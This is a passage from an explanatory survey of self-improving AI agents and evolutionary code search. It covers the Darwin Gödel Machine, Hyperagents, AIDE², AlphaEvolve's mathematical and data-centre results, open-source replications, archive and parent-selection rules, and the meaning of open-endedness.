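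These hyperagents initially scored 0.0 on maths grading, but after 50 iterations their best new task agents had a median score of 0.630. Agents from the hand-customised DGM stayed at 0.0 in a similar test. The transferred hyperagents contained both a task agent and a meta agent, so Zhang and colleagues also transferred each part separately, pairing it with the original version of the other.

| Transferred part | imp@50 in the five runs | Median |
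|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent, which worked in every run. This is good evidence that the evolved meta agents were better at improving other agents, including on a new kind of task.

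The size of the improvement is less clear, because the original task agent again scored zero for answering in the wrong format. A meta agent that reads the results could find and fix this fault, and the underlying model, o4-mini, might then grade fairly well without further changes. Zhang and colleagues don't report a score for the original agent with only the format corrected. ProofAutoGrader, a grader with a detailed human-written prompt, scored 0.670 on the same test, so the evolved agents roughly matched existing work.

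### Memory and performance tracking

The evolved meta agents had developed tools that nobody had asked for. One tool records every agent's score and compares the average of the last five scores with the average of the previous five. If these are 0.60 and 0.55, it reports a trend of +0.05. This helps the meta agent distinguish steady progress from a single lucky score.

Another tool stores notes in a file that later generations can read. According to the notes from one run, the agent from generation 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but rejected too many good ones. Generation 64 was better balanced and judged 61% correctly. Generation 66 accepted 94% of papers and judged only 52% correctly, and the notes list an overcorrection in generation 65 as the cause. The plan was to combine the strictness of generation 55 with the balance of generation 64.

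The meta agents also added a check for cases where one answer dominates the predictions, such as when nearly every paper gets accepted. Some changed their instructions based on how many iterations were left, favoring large redesigns early and cautious fixes at the end.

Zhang and colleagues believe these tools explain the transfer to maths grading. This is plausible because a score history and a notebook are useful for any task, but they did not test it by removing the tools one at a time. Learning to read earlier results before editing might alone account for much of the gain.

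### Whether improvement accelerates

If each improvement makes the next one easier, progress could speed up. Zhang and colleagues say their experiments do not establish that this happens. Their scores levelled off within a few hundred iterations, and they think the fixed tasks and scoring may be the reason.

A score can level off while the meta agent is still improving. Suppose each iteration closes a tenth of the gap between the current score and a ceiling of 0.80. At a score of 0.20, the next gain is 0.06. If the meta agent later becomes twice as good and closes a fifth of the gap, the gain at a score of 0.70 is only 0.02. Improvement@k avoids this problem by giving different meta agents the same starting point. However, Zhang and colleagues measured it only for the first meta agents and for evolved ones, so the results show that skill increased but not whether the increase sped up over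 time.

The test of whether improvements build on each other was less encouraging. DGM-H ran on maths grading for 200 iterations, this time with meta agents that could edit themselves. Runs that started from transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640. Runs from the original agent nearly caught up, reaching 0.610, and the difference was not statistically significant. The transferred meta agents had already reached 0.630 in 50 iterations while fixed, so the longer runs with self-editing added very little.

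Starting from ProofAutoGrader, a transferred meta agent modestly improved accuracy on the full grading benchmark, from 56.1% to 60.1% after 200 iterations.

Measuring progress per iteration also ignores cost. Within the time limit, an evolved agent may make more model calls per iteration than its ancestor, so progress could be faster per iteration but slower per dollar. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal cost.

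In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) argue that self-revision must bring diminishing returns as long as the set of changes an agent can reach stays the same. Rewriting the scaffold could enlarge that set even with frozen weights, for instance by adding a tool that makes a previously impractical edit practical. They expect the frozen model to limit improvement eventually, though progress before then may be uneven. They propose an experiment to test the argument but have not run it.

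*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. In its system, AIDE², an outer agent rewrites an inner agent whose job is to improve code for machine learning, optimization problems and agent scaffolds. This should be a favourable case, because the inner agent's task is itself a search for improvements.

In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites of the inner agent, and seven set a new best score. The inner agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by AIDE-human, a production agent that the company Weco AI had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat AIDE-human on four benchmarks that had not guided the search. One rewrite replaced the growing history in the agent's prompts with a short summary. Another made the agent pursue several strategies instead of always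 refining its best solution.

AIDE-human had been the outer agent throughout that run. Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether AIDE-47, the best inner agent from the first half of the run, would be a better outer agent. Both tried to improve the same inner agent, in three runs of 50 steps each. The average final scores were 0.780 with AIDE-47 and 0.782 with AIDE-human. AIDE-47 got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE-human, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs and they varied.

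AIDE-47 was thus clearly better than the first inner agent at research tasks, but not measurably better than AIDE-human at improving agents. Because AIDE-human was already a strong outer agent, this comparison doesn't show whether AIDE-47 had become better at improving agents than its ancestor, the first inner agent. Srikanth and colleagues did not include runs with the first inner agent as the outer agent, which would have shown this.

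## AlphaEvolve and the evolution of algorithms

Evolutionary search can also look for one good program that solves a given problem, and the agent running the search can stay the same throughout. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which grew out of a simpler system called FunSearch, works this way. It has improved the best known solutions to some open mathematical problems and made Google's data centres more efficient.

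### FunSearch

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, evolved one short Python function at a time. Some of these functions built mathematical objects. To find a large set of points in which no three lie on a line, for example, FunSearch would edit a function that generates the list of points rather than the list itself. A few lines of code may be enough to generate a symmetric set of a thousand points, so one small edit can rearrange the whole set in an orderly way. Other functions made decisions inside a running program, such as which container should take the next item.

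Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Model responses per search | Millions | Thousands |
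| Models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | The strongest available, which do help |
| What the model sees | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, feedback and background material |
| Goals | One score | One or several scores |

AlphaEvolve makes far fewer attempts but puts more into each. This lets it work on problems where a single test takes a lot of computation, such as training a small neural network to see how well it learns.

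### The AlphaEvolve loop

The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which can return several scores. Comments in the code mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change, and everything outside them stays fixed. The starting program has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that returns a constant.

1. AlphaEvolve draws a parent and several other programs from its database.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and instructions for proposing a change. The user can add equations, advice or whole research papers.
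3. A Gemini model writes the change as one or more search-and-replace edits. Each edit quotes the exact lines to remove and gives the lines that take their place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to the parent and runs the child through tests of increasing difficulty. A child that does badly on an early test goes no further.
5. The child and its scores go into the database, which uses islands and a diversity grid to keep different kinds of program available as parents.

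The edit format resembles the tool that the DGM's agents wrote for themselves at node 24. For very short programs, the user can have the model rewrite the whole block instead.

AlphaEvolve's 2025 experiments used two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast, which allowed more ideas to be tried per hour, while Gemini 2.0 Pro was slower but occasionally produced better suggestions. A model can also write extra instructions for the prompt, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database, much as Promptbreeder evolved its mutation prompts. The searching agent's prompt can therefore change during a run, but its code and models stay fixed.

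Scoring again takes the most computing. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing to score one program, and they spread that work over many machines so that scoring doesn't delay the next generation. A separate model call can grade qualities hard to express in code, such as simplicity. Using several scores often helps even when the user cares about only one. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to be built differently, which gives the model more varied examples to learn from.

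### One packing program in the loop

One of the problems was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square so as to maximize the sum of their radii. The best known sum had been 2.6340, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.6358. The candidate below is invented, but it follows the procedure that Novikov and colleagues describe.

The starting program returns five rows of five circles with a radius of 0.1, plus one small circle in a gap between four of them. The small circle has a radius of 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.0414, so the radii sum to 2.5414. The evaluator checks that every circle lies inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlap. It then returns the sum of the radii, or zero if a check fails.

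The prompt contains this program and its score, along with another program from the database that uses staggered rows and scores 2.49. Gemini Flash outputs an edit that quotes the line returning the grid and replaces it with a loop. The loop moves the centres slightly at random, works out the largest radii that fit, and keeps each move that raises the total. In the first test, the child program runs for ten seconds and reaches a valid total of 2.57, which is high enough for it to go on to the second test. There it runs for 1,000 seconds and reaches 2.61. The child program, its score and its packing are then added to the database.

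The next child starts from the packing that scored 2.61 instead of from the grid. Random moves are now less useful because nearly all of them cause an overlap. A child that uses a standard optimizer to adjust all the positions and radii together might reach 2.63, and later children would then make smaller corrections.

Novikov and colleagues saw this pattern in their real searches. Early programs made large gains from crude starting points, and later ones specialized in small refinements. The final packing can therefore result from a whole chain of programs, and the last program might do poorly if it started from the grid.

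AlphaEvolve can also evolve a function that builds the object from scratch, as FunSearch did. Novikov and colleagues suspect that this works better than evolving a search program when the best solution is highly symmetric, and worse when it isn't.

### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

The textbook method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that uses only seven, but more additions. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are themselves 2 × 2 matrices, so applying Strassen's method at both levels multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the textbook method.

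A scheme with r multiplications has the form

AB = L₁(A)·R₁(B)·P₁ + … + Lᵣ(A)·Rᵣ(B)·Pᵣ,

where each L(A) is a weighted sum of the entries of A, each R(B) is a weighted sum of the entries of B, and each P is a fixed matrix that adds the product to the right places in the answer. One of Strassen's seven products, for example, is (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), which goes into the top-left and bottom-right entries.

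AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for such schemes. The starting version was a standard numerical method that fills L, R and P with random numbers and adjusts them step by step until the two sides of the equation nearly agree. Each program's score depended on the smallest r it reached and on how many of its random starts reached it. The evaluator rounded every number in a scheme to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking it, so a scheme that was only approximately right could not pass.

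One series of 15 edits changed the optimizer, the starting values, the range of settings to try and the measure of error. It also added random noise to help the program escape dead ends, and a penalty for numbers far from a whole or half number. The penalty makes sense because the evaluator rounds the numbers, and a scheme full of values like 0.37 will no longer work after rounding.

The evolved programs improved on the best known scheme for 14 sizes of matrix. These are some of the results.

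| Matrices | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 by 3 × 3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5 × 5 by 5 × 5 | 93 | 93 |

The 4 × 4 result got the most attention because Strassen's count of 49 multiplications had stood for 56 years. The saving of one multiplication in 49 compounds when the scheme is applied recursively, with matrices as entries. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices takes five levels of recursion, and (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90, so the new scheme needs about 10% fewer multiplications. It also needs many additions, which reduces the benefit in practice.

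### What later work did to the matrix result

AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to reach 48 multiplications for 4x4 matrices. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) note in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* that Igor Kaporin had already announced a similar result. Kaporin's paper appeared in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve's, and used a conventional numerical method.

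The original AlphaEvolve scheme also relied on complex numbers. It works for real matrices too, but one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, so much of the saving disappears. In June 2025, Dumas and colleagues turned the scheme into one that uses only rational numbers and still needs 48 multiplications. They inserted suitably chosen matrices and their inverses between the factors, as in (AV)(V⁻¹B), which leaves the product AB unchanged.

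This conversion doesn't work for Kaporin's scheme. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) proves that no scheme over the real numbers is equivalent to it. Kaporin's and AlphaEvolve's schemes are therefore different algorithms, and AlphaEvolve's turned out to be more useful.

Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, later found a version less prone to rounding errors. By one standard measure, its error bound grows with matrix size n roughly as n^2.34, compared with n^2.63 for their first version. The new version uses 284 additions and simple scalings for each set of 48 multiplications.

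In 2022, AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system that used reinforcement learning, found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. No such scheme is known for real or complex numbers, and Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* still listed that problem as unsolved in August 2026.

The cost of multiplying very large n × n matrices depends mainly on the exponent, the power of n at which the work grows. The scheme with 48 multiplications gives an exponent of about 2.79, but theorists had already proved an exponent of about 2.37 with methods too unwieldy for practical use. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowered the theoretical record further. Here AlphaEvolve's task was to design a better optimizer for a numerical problem that mathematicians had already formulated.

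### Other mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in analysis, geometry, combinatorics and number theory. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases, improved on it in about 20%, and fell short in the rest. Many of the matched solutions are probably already optimal, so matching one doesn't necessarily mean the search failed.

The improvements varied in size. For packing hexagons into a larger hexagon, AlphaEvolve reduced the side length of the outer hexagon from 4.000 to 3.942. For Paul Erdős's problem about how much two sets of numbers must overlap, it lowered the best upper bound only from 0.380926 to 0.380924. It also found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres that all touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record.

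All of these results are constructions, which show that a result is achievable but not that it is the best possible. The arrangement of 593 spheres proves that at least 593 will fit, and anyone can check it by measuring distances. Ruling out 594 would take a different kind of proof.

Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner followed this up with a study of 67 problems, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve again rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved several. In some cases it also generalized solutions for particular sizes into a formula that works for every size. Testing each program on many sizes can encourage this, because a program tuned to one size scores badly. The mathematicians also passed some constructions to other AI systems, which proved that the constructions work in general. The study mentions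 separate work that used AlphaEvolve to show that some problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem, are hard to solve even approximately.

People still had to choose the problems and state them well. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says that most of the first experiments took only hours to set up, but Tao and Gómez-Serrano had suggested most of the problems that led to discoveries and advised on how to present them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months refining their problem descriptions for AlphaEvolve, because they often noticed a missing constraint only after seeing the first results.

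Other AI methods have since proved far more famous results.

### Results inside Google

Google's Borg system decides which machine in a data centre should run each job. A machine can run out of processors while it still has plenty of free memory, or the other way round, and no job can then use what is left. An early version of AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that ranks the available machines. The result is short enough to write out:

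score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job would take half of both on machine A, but half of the free processor capacity and a tenth of the free memory on machine B. Machine A scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3, and machine B scores −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The rule picks A because the job uses its resources evenly. On B, a few more jobs of this kind would use up the processors and strand most of the memory.

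AlphaEvolve tested candidate rules in a simulator with records of past workloads. The researchers then tried the best rule on more recent workloads that the search had not used, and it beat the rule already in production. After Google adopted the new rule everywhere, it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. This is strong evidence by the standards of this field, since the gain held up on new data and in real use, although all the measurements are Google's own. A bad rule couldn't have done much damage, because Borg applies the rule only to machines that can already run the job.

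Another search sped up a kernel (a small program tuned to a particular chip) that multiplies large matrices when Google trains its Gemini models. The kernel cuts the matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the hardware. With AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing tile sizes, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule written by Google's experts, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. The two figures are consistent if the kernel had accounted for about a twentieth of training time.

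AlphaEvolve also sped up one configuration of FlashAttention, a kernel that many language models use, by 32%. Tests on random inputs checked each edit, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. In chip design, it removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, though Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that tools Google uses later in the design process independently removed the same bits.

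### Feedback to later models

AlphaEvolve used Gemini models to write a faster kernel for training Gemini models. The models' weights stay fixed during the search, so the kernel doesn't improve the run that produced it. The benefit comes months later, when Google has trained the next model with the kernel and AlphaEvolve can call that model.

So far this loop is weak. A 1% saving in training time makes a model slightly cheaper to train but not more capable, unless Google spends the saving on more training. Even ten savings of 1% would add up to less than 10%, and each would require AlphaEvolve to find something new to speed up. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate. As a next step, they suggest improving models more directly by training new ones on the solutions that AlphaEvolve finds.

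### Deployments reported in 2026

Google has since used AlphaEvolve more widely. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026), it is now a regular tool in the design of Google's AI chips. It also reduced by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. In two days, it found better rules for managing a cache, work that had previously taken people months.

AlphaEvolve also improved a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, which led to 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. A neural network for planning the flow of power through an electricity grid had found workable solutions in 14% of cases, and AlphaEvolve raised that to more than 88%. Using AlphaEvolve, the transport company FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4%, and the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models.

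These figures come from a company promoting its own product, and the report gives few details about how strong the earlier versions were. A doubling of training speed, for example, may mean that the original code was slow. The reports still show that the method is useful outside mathematics when customers can measure what they want. In July 2026, Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

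### Which parts of AlphaEvolve matter

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and compared the results at the same computing budget. They used two tasks, matrix multiplication and the sphere problem, and averaged three runs of each version.

| Version | What changed | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | Every request starts from the original program | Both tasks |
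| No context | The prompt leaves out background on the problem | Both tasks |
| No evolved instructions | The model doesn't write additions to the prompt | Matrices |
| No full-file evolution | Only the measure of error can change | Matrices |
| Small model only | One small model writes all the edits | Matrices |

Every removal made the results clearly worse. It makes sense that restricting edits to the measure of error hurt, since the winning program's 15 edits also changed the optimizer, the starting values and the settings. The harm from using only a small model is more surprising, because FunSearch had gained nothing from larger ones. A likely reason is that AlphaEvolve's prompts and programs are much longer, and a small model may struggle to make several consistent changes across hundreds of lines.

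Novikov and colleagues present these results as curves of a combined score, so it's hard to tell how many multiplications each part saved or how many spheres it added. Two tasks are also too few to show that evolution beats independent sampling in general. Both are difficult problems on which progress came in many small steps, and building on earlier programs should help most on such problems.

### OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve

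Google hasn't released AlphaEvolve's code, but other developers have built open versions from the published description. OpenEvolve, by Asankhaya Sharma, keeps the main design and lets the user choose which language models write the edits.

ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, is designed to find good programs with fewer attempts. Before testing a child program, it compares the code with programs already in the archive and rejects near copies. It also tracks which models have produced the most improvement and sends them more requests. On the circle-packing problem, ShinkaEvolve slightly beat AlphaEvolve's total after about 150 programs. It had the advantage of coming later, when its developers already knew that a better packing existed.

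*CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces a third open system and compares it with these two on nine problems, with the same budget for each. CodeEvolve did better than both on six problems. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five, in some cases with open-weight models. CodeEvolve's own developers ran the comparison, and they could not run AlphaEvolve, so AlphaEvolve's budget may have been quite different. Still, the results suggest that much of AlphaEvolve's success on these problems comes from the published method, since other teams could reproduce part of that success without Google's models or code.

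## Archives, parent selection and open-endedness

A search that edits only its best variant can get stuck, because some improvements take two edits and the first one lowers the score. Suppose an agent's prompt explains how to use its editing tool. Replacing the tool with a better one may lower the score, because the instructions are now wrong. Correcting the prompt could then raise the score well above its original level, but the search can't make this second edit if it has already discarded the agent.

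Keeping weak variants in the archive lets the search build on them later. GEPA's Pareto front keeps prompts that score highest on at least one example, and the DGM keeps any agent that can still edit code. Editing weak agents leaves fewer edits for strong ones, so the search needs a rule for dividing edits between them.

### The DGM's selection rule

Zhang and colleagues give each agent in the DGM's archive a weight. It depends on the agent's score α, between 0 and 1, and on n, the number of its children that can still edit code:

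w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 and equals one half at a score of 0.5. The second factor shrinks as the agent produces more working children. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the total weight of the archive. Here is the calculation for an archive of three agents.

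| Agent | Score | Working children | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 11% |
| B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 0.50 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 24% |

C has the best score but only a 24% chance of being selected as a parent, because it already has four children. With no children, its chance would be 61%. In this range of scores, an agent's weight roughly doubles with ten more points and halves with its first working child.

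Every agent with a less than perfect score has some chance of being picked as a parent, so in principle the search can still build on any of them. In a short run, that chance may be too small to matter. If the archive held agent A and 40 others, and each of the others had a score of 0.40 and one child, the search would pick A about once in 114 draws. The DGM's runs lasted only 80 iterations.

The midpoint of 0.5 suits agents that score between 0.2 and 0.5. The curve flattens at higher scores, so agents scoring 0.80 and 0.90 would get almost the same first factor (0.95 and 0.98). *Hyperagents* moves the midpoint to the average of the three best scores so far. If that average is 0.90, the same two agents get first factors of 0.27 and 0.50.

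### What the archive added

To test the archive, Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM with two simpler rules. Under one, the DGM always edits the best agent so far. Under the other, it keeps no archive and always edits the latest agent that still works. The scores are percentages on the tasks that guided the search.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
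| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The version of the DGM without an archive barely improved, but it is a weak baseline. After a bad edit it has to continue from the damaged agent, and only 32.5% of its children could still edit code, compared with 51.3% for the full DGM. Any search that can return to an earlier version avoids this problem, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether keeping weak agents helps.

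Always editing the best agent is the fairer comparison, since the Self-Improving Coding Agent works in roughly this way. This variant achieved about two thirds of the full DGM's gain on both benchmarks, so the best estimate is that the remaining third came from also building on weaker agents.

That estimate is uncertain because there were so few runs. Zhang and colleagues repeated only the full DGM, and only on Polyglot, where its scores varied little. If the simpler version's scores vary as little, its 30.0% is clearly worse. But they may well vary more, since one lucky early score can commit the whole search to a poor agent. There is no measure of variation on SWE-bench, where one full run cost about $22,000.

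### The DGM's tree

Each agent in the archive has one parent, so the archive forms a tree with the first agent at its root. In the SWE-bench run, many successful branches passed through agents that scored lower than their parents. Node 24, the agent with the exact-text editing tool, has a dense cluster of descendants.

The lineage of the final best agent contains two dips, at iterations 4 and 56, where the new agent scored below its parent but a later descendant beat every agent before it. A search that always edited the best agent would not have chosen either of these lower-scoring agents to edit.

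Some of these dips may only be measurement error. An agent that solves 40% of tasks in the long run will often score six percentage points too high or too low on a sample of 60 tasks. In that case, the archive would still have helped by keeping a good agent from being discarded after one unlucky test. The tree alone doesn't show whether the archive did this or carried the search through a real loss of ability.

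The archive also let the search try the same idea several times, as with the different tools for small edits at nodes 6 and 24. If the search had committed to node 6's more complicated tool, it might have used its remaining edits to repair that tool.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM's parent selection rule is based on the assumption that high-scoring agents will have good children. This can be wrong because, as University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) explains, an edit may make an agent better at editing code without immediately raising its benchmark score. Some high-scoring agents also have code that is hard to improve further.

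*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) therefore judges an agent by its clade, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The system pools all the test results in the clade and rates the agent by the share of passes. In this invented example, agents A and B have two children each.

| Agent | Own tests passed | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
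| A | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| B | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 18 of 30 (60%) |

Between these two, the DGM's rule would pick A 73% of the time because A has the higher score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine usually picks B because B's children improved and A's children got worse.

It chooses the parent by Thompson sampling, a standard method for dividing a budget among options of uncertain value. For each agent, the program draws a random number from a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that peaks near the agent's rating and narrows as results accumulate. If the agent's clade has S passes and F failures, the distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), so A draws from Beta(13, 19) and B from Beta(19, 13). The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent, and B's draw is higher than A's about 94% of the time.

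In a real search, the four children would also compete. An agent with only one or two results has a wide curve, so the number drawn from it is sometimes very high, which gives new agents a chance of being selected. As the budget runs out, the program narrows all the curves, so the search increasingly selects the agents that look best.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates testing from editing. The DGM tests each new working agent on a whole batch of tasks before it moves on. Wang and colleagues' system runs one task at a time and uses Thompson sampling again, this time on each agent's own results, to decide which agent to test. An agent that fails its first few tasks therefore gets few further tests. The program creates a new agent only when

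N^a ≥ number of agents,

where N is the number of tests so far and a is a setting between 0 and 1. With a = 0.5, a search with ten agents runs 100 tests before it adds an eleventh.

At the end, the program returns the agent with the highest cautious estimate, which is a low percentile of the agent's beta distribution. At the 5th percentile, an agent that passed all three of its tests gets 0.47, while one that passed 40 of 50 gets about 0.69. The program picks the second agent despite its lower pass rate because three tests are too few to rule out luck.

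### How well the clade rating works

Wang and colleagues use a theorem to connect their rating to Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine. They define an agent's true potential as the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. Knowing this potential exactly would be enough to reproduce the Gödel Machine's decisions in a simplified setting where only the final agent's score counts, proofs use none of the budget, and each edit uses one unit of it.

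The actual rating is a rough substitute, because it averages over the clade while the theorem concerns the clade's best member. A clade with one excellent agent and ten poor ones would get a low rating. The program partly corrects for this by testing high-scoring agents more often, so they carry more weight in the total.

Wang and colleagues also measured how well different ratings of an agent correlated with the long-term success of its lineage. The score-based ratings that the DGM and the Self-Improving Coding Agent use had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44 on the two coding benchmarks, while the clade rating had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78. Some advantage is expected because the clade rating already includes results from descendants. But the low correlations for the score-based ratings still show that an agent's own score is a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve.

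The clade rating seems mainly to save computing, and its effect on the final agents was modest. On SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent scored 56.67%, while the other two systems reached between 50% and 54%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's search needed less than half as much processor time as the DGM's. In the later comparison that included ELITE, the Huxley-Gödel Machine led the DGM by about two points on each of three benchmarks.

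*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) replaces scores with comparisons. A judge compares agents in pairs, and the program gives each agent a strength θ that best explains the results under the Bradley-Terry model, a formula also used for ranking players:

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)).

An agent whose strength is one unit higher than its opponent's should win 73% of the time. The ranking by strength then determines how often each agent becomes a parent. This could help when a judge can pick the better of two agents but gives unreliable marks out of ten.

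All these rules use the archive to determine where to edit next. Liu and colleagues object that earlier systems use the archive only as a leaderboard, so their system also gives the editor logs from other lineages.

### Islands and diversity grids

Selecting programs by score tends to fill an archive with relatives of one successful program. AlphaEvolve and similar systems limit this by dividing the archive.

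One way to preserve diversity is to keep several separate populations, known as islands. The search picks parents and compares programs only within an island, so a strong program can't displace those on other islands. If one island contains a good random search for packing circles, a method based on geometry can still develop on another, even if it scores worse for a long time. Occasionally, the search copies a good solution from one island to another. FunSearch did this more drastically, by emptying the worse half of its islands at regular intervals and restarting each with a top program from one of the remaining islands.

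Islands need a large enough budget. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran ShinkaEvolve with five islands for 500 to 800 programs per problem. Each island therefore got only 100 to 160 programs, which gave it fewer chances to build on its own discoveries.

A diversity grid keeps the best program of each kind. The developer picks a few measurable features, such as length and running time, and divides each into ranges. Each combination of ranges is a cell that holds one program. This hypothetical grid for the circle-packing problem shows the best sum of radii in each cell.

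| | Runs in under 10 seconds | Takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 lines | 2.54 | 2.58 |
| 50 lines or more | 2.57 | 2.62 |

A new program enters the grid only if it scores higher than the program already in its cell. A short, fast program that scores 2.56 therefore replaces one that scores 2.54, but a long, slow program that scores 2.61 does not enter, even though it is better than the programs in the other three cells. If the search picks a cell at random and edits the program in it, short, fast programs get a quarter of the edits however badly they score.

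The method depends on the choice of features. Two programs can use the same idea but differ in length, or have the same length and running time but use completely different mathematics. ShinkaEvolve addresses a related problem by rejecting near copies of existing programs, but a program can still repeat an old idea in new wording. It is unclear how much islands and grids each contribute to AlphaEvolve's results, since Novikov and colleagues' ablations did not remove either one separately.

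### What open-ended means

Zhang and colleagues describe the DGM's search as open-ended and refer to a 2024 definition by Edward Hughes and colleagues. Under that definition, a system is open-ended for a given observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. Its products are novel if they keep surprising an observer who has seen only the earlier ones, and learnable if studying the earlier ones helps the observer make sense of those that follow.

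Both conditions are necessary. A program that prints random characters produces a new text every time, but nobody can learn anything from the earlier texts. A search that only raises an agent's number of retries from three to four to five is easy to follow but soon stops surprising anyone. The history of technology meets both conditions because few people in 1900 could have predicted the transistor, yet an engineer can learn how one idea led to the next.

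The definition concerns what a system keeps doing, so a run of 80 iterations cannot establish that a system meets it. A run can still provide evidence on whether the inventions were new to a knowledgeable observer and whether new ones kept appearing.

### How new the DGM's inventions were

People had already built close equivalents of the DGM's main inventions.

| Found by the DGM | Earlier hand-built equivalent |
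|---|---|
| Replacing an exact piece of text and viewing part of a file | Anthropic's text editor for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) |
| Making several attempts and having a model choose the best | The Ensemble operator in AFlow (2024) |
| Showing the model its earlier attempts before it tries again | Self-refine (2023) |

The DGM's first agent also lacked a standard editing feature by design. Zhang and colleagues kept the agent simple so that improvements would be easy to see. The first hyperagent had a similar editor, described in much the same words, but that editor could already replace exact text, insert lines and undo changes. Part of the DGM's gain on SWE-bench therefore came from restoring a feature its developers had left out.

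Rediscovering a good tool still takes some ability, since the search had to identify the problem, produce working code and keep the version that helped. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data probably included many code editors, so the results were easy for a software engineer to learn from and not very novel to them.

A large tree may contain many versions of the same few ideas, so its size is not evidence of variety. Gurkan and colleagues found this repetition in chains of model-written edits, although those chains had no archive or selection to keep them varied.

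With a fixed designer, the DGM's gains also tapered off after the early iterations, and the *Hyperagents* runs plateaued within a few hundred iterations.

### What the searches could not change

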